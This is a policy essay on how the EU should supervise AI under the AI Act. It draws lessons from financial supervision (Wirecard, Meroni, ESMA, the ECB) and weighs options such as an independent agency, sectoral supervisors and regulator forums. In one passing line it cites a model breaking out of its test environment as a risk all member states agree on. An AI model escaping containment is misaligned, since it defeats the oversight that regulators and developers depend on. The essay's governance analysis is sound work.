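The AI Office has fewer staff than the ECB, and Paech and Cohen's *Regulatory governance of the digital economy* concludes that governments need to commit resources on the scale of the financial reforms that followed the 2008 crisis. How far to follow that advice depends on how similar AI is to finance. So does the case for several proposals to reorganise AI supervision, whose supporters cite financial supervision or easily could.

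### The case for learning from finance

Paech and Cohen used eighteen case studies, according to LSE, some from the financial crisis and some from the later growth of digital finance. They identified six recurring difficulties, drew lessons from each and asked how well those lessons fit the digital economy:

- Supervisors know less than the firms they supervise.
- They struggle to recognise systemic risk, in the financial sense, before it does damage.
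- Rules age quickly when the market changes quickly.
- Late intervention is harder, because companies and customers have already adapted to the gap in the rules.
- Rules that look sound on paper may not work in practice.
- Countries have to coordinate.

One practical lesson is that reporting duties need to be in place before a crisis, so that supervisors can see risks in time to act. Paech, of the LSE, gives the example of lenders outside the banking rules, which did some $60 trillion of bank-like business before 2008 with almost no oversight. He also wants rules to follow what a company does instead of its legal form. BaFin's classification of Wirecard as a technology company shows why. Finally, he recommends preparing emergency procedures in advance. American authorities improvised when Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers got into trouble in 2008, but they had procedures ready when Silicon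 Valley Bank failed in 2023, and the result was comparatively orderly.

To illustrate the harm of delay, he cites the AI Act's exemption for high-risk systems already on the market, which covers more systems with each postponement. Novelli and colleagues had criticised this exemption in 2024, arguing that product-safety law normally covers everything on the market, whenever it arrived, and that the exemption favours established companies over newcomers.

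Case studies from finance can show how financial supervisors went wrong, but not whether finance is the best source of lessons for overseeing AI. Medicines also cross borders, and regulators examine them before patients take them. Novelli and colleagues chose the EU's medicines and food safety agencies as models for an AI agency.

Paech acknowledges a large weakness in the comparison. After 2008, financial supervisors could at least agree on one aim, stability. Digital regulators have to weigh privacy, competition, free expression and innovation against one another, and technical standards cannot settle those political choices. He recommends binding cooperation where countries' interests align and accepting lasting differences elsewhere.

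Financial supervisors share an aim more than AI supervisors do, but the difference is easy to overstate. The Dutch and Belgian governments both wanted stability in 2008, but they broke up Fortis because each put its own country first. The aims of AI supervision also vary across the AI Act. No member state wants a model that breaks out of its test environment, so the rules for the most advanced models come fairly close to having a shared aim, whereas people disagree about what is fair in credit scoring and CV sorting. Finance is therefore probably a better guide to supervising models than to supervising systems.

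### Licences and capital ratios

Model developers don't need a licence, so the AI Office lacks the influence that bank supervisors have because they can refuse or withdraw one. The lesson of Malta's crypto licence, that an authority should resolve problems before giving approval, therefore applies to few AI companies. The EU could remove this difference by licensing the most advanced models, but the AI Office's 36 evaluators would then have to examine each one before release.

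Bank supervisors also have an agreed measure to work with, the capital ratio. If a bank's ratio is 8% and its supervisor thinks 10% is safe, both know that the bank has to raise capital, sell assets or lend less. AI has no agreed equivalent. Training computation is a poor substitute, and test results depend on the test, the tools the model is allowed to use and the skill of the tester.

Capital absorbs a bank's losses whatever caused them, whereas a safeguard against cyberattacks does nothing about manipulation. Even with a perfect measure of dangerous capabilities, an AI supervisor could not set an equivalent of the capital ratio, because developers have no general reserve that protects against every kind of harm.

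A capital ratio gives a bank supervisor a reason to act that it can explain to a court, although ratios can mislead. Dexia had an excellent one three months before its rescue. AI supervisors will have to base more decisions on judgement, and this affects which kind of body can legally make them.

### Developers outside the EU

Most leading model developers are American or Chinese, with Mistral the best-known European exception. A foreign bank that wants European depositors usually sets up a licensed subsidiary in the EU, with its own capital and managers the supervisor can question. A foreign model developer needs only a representative there, and can keep its engineers and test records abroad.

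Icesave showed what can happen when savers depend on a foreign authority, but Britain could at least question the Icelandic authority responsible for Landsbanki. In Paech's account, the American federal government has moved towards lighter regulation and towards overriding the states' AI laws. The AI Office may therefore find that nobody in Washington collects the information it needs. Novelli and colleagues expected American decisions to influence European authorities in any case, because American companies dominate the market.

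A large home country can also resist foreign rules by threatening tariffs, which Iceland was never in a position to do to Britain. In April 2026, members of the European Parliament prepared a resolution on the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, and expressed concern about foreign pressure to weaken it, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs implore European Commission to toughen up implementation of Digital Markets Act*.

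### An office inside the Commission

The European Commission (2024) placed the AI Office in its department for communications networks and technology, under that department's annual management plan. Novelli and colleagues point out that the Office has no legal personality and that the Commission makes the binding decisions. By contrast, the EU treaties forbid the ECB from taking instructions from governments or other EU institutions. The EBA, ESMA and EIOPA each have legal personality, and their founding laws require them to act independently.

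The Commission's other business with the companies' home governments could influence its enforcement. *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), from the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, warns of bias in both directions. The Commission might relax enforcement to avoid American retaliation, or punish foreign companies too harshly in the mistaken belief that this would make Europe less dependent on their technology.

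Verfassungsblog (2025) described reports that the Digital Markets Act had become part of trade talks with the United States, though the Commission denied this. Worries about trade pressure mainly concern the laws on platforms and digital markets. They do not show that trade policy has changed a decision under the AI Act, and the AI Office has hardly had time to make any.

Legal independence also does not guarantee impartial supervision. The EBA was legally independent when its board, whose members were too close to one another, rejected the finding against the Danish and Estonian supervisors. The AI Office is instead too close to the people who negotiate trade and promote industry. A reform can easily replace one problem with the other, for example if it creates a new AI agency but fills the board with national authorities.

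### The Meroni doctrine and the short-selling case

EU law limits the powers that legislators can give an agency. The limit comes from a 1950s case in which Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged its bill under a scheme that charged steelmakers for scrap metal. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private bodies run the scheme.

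In 1958 the Court of Justice ruled that the High Authority could not give outside bodies powers it did not have itself, or wide discretion over policy. It could delegate only clearly defined executive powers whose use a court could review. In the Romano case of 1981, the Court also appeared to bar such bodies from making general rules. The treaties divide power between particular institutions, and the judges did not want outside bodies to upset that balance or escape review.

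The financial crisis tested this doctrine. A 2012 regulation allowed ESMA to impose binding restrictions or bans on companies' short selling in an emergency. Britain sued, arguing that the regulation gave ESMA too much political discretion. Advocate General Jääskinen, an adviser to the Court of Justice of the European Union, recommended annulling the power because it went beyond harmonising national laws, according to the Court's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Council & Parliament* (2013).

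The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed and dismissed the case on 22 January 2014, relying on the many conditions attached to the power (*Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council*, 2014). ESMA can act only against a threat to financial markets or stability that has cross-border implications, and only if national authorities have done nothing or too little. It must consult the EU's systemic risk board, notify the national authorities and consider the harm a measure might do to markets. It must also review each measure at least every three months.

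European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU* (2014) explains that EU agencies can adopt general measures as well as individual decisions, since the treaties now let courts review both. The treaty articles on delegating powers to the Commission do not prevent legislators from giving powers to agencies too. A law that harmonises the single market can set up an agency and, where necessary, let it make decisions about particular companies.

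The old limit on discretion remained in place. In *Assessment of the Judgment of the European Court of Justice*, Repasi (2014) considered what the ruling meant for the planned system for winding down failing banks, and quoted the Court's requirement that powers be "precisely delineated" and open to review. When legislators created the Single Resolution Board later that year, they let it draw up the plan for a failing bank but gave the Commission 24 hours to endorse the plan or object to its discretionary parts. In 2024 the Court held that the Board's plan for Banco Popular had become binding only through the Commission's endorsement.

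An AI agency could therefore probably demand documents, run evaluations and fine a provider that had not published its summary of training content. Its legal position would be weaker if it had to decide how much risk of cyberattacks Europe should accept in return for a more useful model. In 2025, Bruegel suggested dividing responsibility for the platform laws so that the Commission would decide which companies the strictest rules cover, and an agency would audit those companies and penalise breaches. Under the AI Act, the Commission could similarly keep the power to designate models below the computing threshold.

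The ECB is a poor legal precedent for such an agency, because the treaties allow governments to give it tasks in banking supervision but contain no similar provision for AI.

### An independent AI agency

Supporters of an agency argue that an institution cannot credibly both make political decisions and enforce rules impartially. A neutral enforcer would protect the public from trade deals that harm it, and foreign companies from fines that serve industrial policy. It could also have its own budget and recruit for its own needs.

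Members of the European Parliament had already proposed an independent AI Office that would be almost a full agency during the negotiations on the AI Act, according to PYMNTS's *MEPs push for new office to enforce the EU's AI rulebook*. The idea returned in a broader form in February 2026, when a draft parliamentary report called for a competition authority outside the Commission that would also enforce digital rules, according to MLex's *EU lawmaker calls for 'independent European Competition Authority'* (2026).

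Koomen and Zenner propose a three-step route to an independent European digital agency, described in Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026). A forum of existing regulators would come first. With its 2028–2034 budget, the EU would then turn its Health and Digital Executive Agency into an enforcement agency for the largest platforms and model providers. Treaty changes would later make the agency fully independent. They see an opportunity now because the Commission is about to review its digital laws.

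The main objection is that this would take years and might not succeed. Governments dislike paying for new EU bodies, and neither they nor the Commission likes giving up powers. Novelli and colleagues add that an agency could become isolated, or reduce its workload by declaring itself responsible only for "pure AI". Koomen and Zenner's reply is to build on an existing agency and move in stages. Novelli and colleagues expect an agency to keep close ties with its parent department in the Commission, as most do. Those ties would make it less isolated, but also somewhat less independent.

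Another Bruegel article, *How can a political European Commission be an effective digital watchdog*, argues for moving enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to an agency because the law attracts heavy political pressure and its legal framework is stable. The AI Act also attracts pressure, but legislators amended it before most of the high-risk rules had started to apply. By Bruegel's test, it may be too early to move the AI Act's enforcement to an agency.

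Bruegel points out that the EU already has independent agencies with the power to fine companies. One in finance is ESMA, which has fined rating agencies. Supporters could also cite stronger evidence from the German study, which found that the ECB ended the lenient treatment of larger banks. But the EBA's vote on Danske suggests that an agency also needs decision-makers who do not work for the national authorities.

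### A stronger AI Office in the Commission

The Commission and the legislators chose this option in the Digital Omnibus, partly for coherence. If one company provides a model, an assistant built on it and a search engine, the same institution can examine all three. The Commission can also make the discretionary decisions that an agency could not, and nobody has to wait for a new institution to be set up while models improve every few months.

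The objection to the Commission as supervisor is that it faces pressure from trade and industrial policy. *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness* (2025), from CERRE, a Brussels research centre on regulation, describes two further conflicts of interest. The Commission may judge its own laws too kindly, and its political work may make it reluctant to penalise member states. CERRE proposes giving legislation, enforcement, evaluation and industrial strategy to separate teams, and hiring more engineers and data scientists. A more ambitious version of the proposal would split the Commission into a political executive, a regulatory authority and an agency for the internal market.

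Separate teams would help keep trade negotiators out of technical evaluations, but they would help less at the end of a case, when the same commissioners still decide on the fine. Publishing the technical findings would make them harder to ignore. But Novelli and colleagues warn that the Commission can refuse access to documents to protect companies' commercial interests, and they want it to interpret that exception narrowly for the AI Office.

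Supporters could also cite the ECB, which both sets interest rates and supervises banks but is required by law to keep the two tasks apart, with separate staff for supervision. Another example is the EBA's 2011 stress test, when the agency was independent but had too few people to check the results. Hiring more evaluators might improve AI supervision sooner than changing the supervisor's legal status.

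### Sectoral supervisors in the lead

Other reformers would start where AI causes harm. A banking supervisor already visits banks, knows how they approve loans and can order changes within days, while the AI Office may have no experience with lending. Passador's *The ECB's Approach to AI Governance under the AI Act* proposes that the ECB actively help oversee credit-scoring AI, with regular audits for bias and systemic risks. She argues that the ECB must apply all EU law relevant to its supervision, which could include the AI Act. The ECB and the AI Office would have clearly separate roles and exchange information through a "structured dialogue".

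Some governments also want to keep AI supervision at national level, though partly to protect their own authorities' powers. In January 2026 Italy, Germany and others asked to limit the AI Office's new powers and exclude sensitive areas (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Can EU plans to centralize AI law enforcement endure pushback*). The final Omnibus left several such areas, including AI systems provided by banks, with national authorities.

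One objection to Passador's proposal is that the ECB's job is to keep banks sound, and a biased scoring system can still be profitable. Passador replies that the ECB must respect fundamental rights in all its work, citing the Steinhoff case, in which bondholders sued the ECB over losses on Greek debt. But a duty to respect rights in its own decisions is much narrower than a duty to look for discrimination at banks. Her proposal would probably need a clearer mandate from legislators and staff who know anti-discrimination law.

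Supporters of using industry supervisors to oversee AI cite financial experience. Novelli and colleagues refer to bank supervisors' practice in testing models, and Passador to the ECB's reviews of banks' computer systems and governance. (The bank Intesa Sanpaolo helped fund Novelli's work through his university, though few people would dispute that bank supervisors have this experience.) But the experience mostly concerns models that predict losses. Wirecard is an argument against relying too much on industry supervisors, because its parent company did not fit neatly into any industry, and neither does an AI agent sold to both banks and hospitals.

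### Standing forums of regulators

In *From principles to practice*, Borgogno and Perrazzelli (2025), who work at Banca d'Italia but write in a personal capacity, put less hope in new laws. They argue that countries are unlikely to agree on common AI rules soon, but that their authorities can start sharing knowledge now. No authority has enough experts or time to deal with AI alone. A financial supervisor worried about banks' dependence on three model providers has the same problem as a competition authority worried about those providers' market power.

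They want cooperation to grow from the bottom up, starting with permanent forums in each country. Their examples include the following.

| Country | Forum | Main participants |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum | Regulators for data protection, competition, communications and finance |
| Canada | Canadian Digital Regulators Forum, 2023 | Authorities for broadcasting and telecommunications, competition, privacy and copyright |
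| Netherlands | Digital Regulation Cooperation Platform, 2021 | Authorities for competition and consumers, financial markets, data protection and media |
| Ireland | Digital Regulators Group, 2022 | Authorities for communications, data protection, competition and media |
| France | National coordination network, 2024 | Digital regulators and government ministries |

In Canada, other agencies can join when a topic concerns them. The British forum also started an international network in 2023, where the national groups share information. The Dutch platform has a chamber for AI, where eight authorities discuss cases at three levels, from working staff to board members. It met ten times in just over a year. The Dutch department that hosts it started with €1 million in 2023, and the government planned to raise this to €3.6 million by 2026, which is still less than a new agency would cost.

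These figures show that regulators meet, but not that they prevent more harm. The forums also depend on goodwill. The British one, for example, cannot overrule its members. Authorities do need shared knowledge before they can use any stronger power well, as Borgogno and Perrazzelli might reply, but shared knowledge does not resolve a disagreement between two authorities that both fully understand a case. France's choice to include ministries could make policy more coherent, but after Wirecard, ESMA saw BaFin's close contact with its ministry as a risk.

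Borgogno and Perrazzelli's example from finance is the Bank of England's AI Consortium, a group of companies and experts that began in 2024 and was too new to have produced results. They could also cite the joint teams that inspect banks' technology suppliers under DORA. Their opponents could cite the pre-2008 committees of national supervisors, which met regularly but could not agree on common action in the crisis. Koomen and Zenner want an EU version of the British forum, but only as a short-lived first step. Europe's financial committees did eventually become agencies, but only in response to the crisis.

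### Fewer bodies, or some useful overlap

More than 300 bodies enforce the EU's digital rules, according to Koomen and Zenner. Novelli and colleagues would begin by merging the AI Act's scientific panel with its advisory forum, which represents companies, civil society and academia. A single body could discuss the technical and social sides of a problem together and give the Commission, the AI Board and national authorities the same advice. The concern is that companies would sit beside the experts who advise on which of their models pose a systemic risk under the Act. Working groups within the merged body could ease this concern. If a merger proved impossible, the two groups could publish a joint annual report.

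The financial agencies could serve as an example against the merger. The EBA and ESMA consult stakeholder groups but keep them separate from the people who investigate and decide.

Novelli and colleagues would also give the AI Board power to correct national decisions, as the European Data Protection Board can in some cross-border cases. They worry particularly about governments that might use facial recognition against protesters. They also propose a hub to coordinate the AI bodies with the EU authorities for data protection, cybersecurity, medicines and banking. They cite Italy's data protection authority, which suspended ChatGPT when no other authority in the EU did.

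The same example can support the opposite argument. If the authorities had needed a common decision first, perhaps none of them would have acted. Overlap lets one authority make up for another's caution or mistake, and it gives each a reason to work carefully, since another may examine the same case. Novelli and colleagues accept a version of this argument. If the AI Office became an agency, they would let the Commission keep some units with the same tasks, so that the Commission could notice when the agency was going wrong. They cite studies of public agencies in general, not of financial supervision.

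The ECB's right to take over the supervision of a smaller bank is a precedent for overlapping powers, but overlap carries a risk. At Danske Bank, each of the two supervisors was reassured by the other's work. ESMA's short-selling power avoids some of that confusion by giving national authorities the first chance to act. Legislators could give the AI Office a similar reserve power over systems that national authorities supervise, allowing it to take up a complaint if they neglect it past a set deadline.
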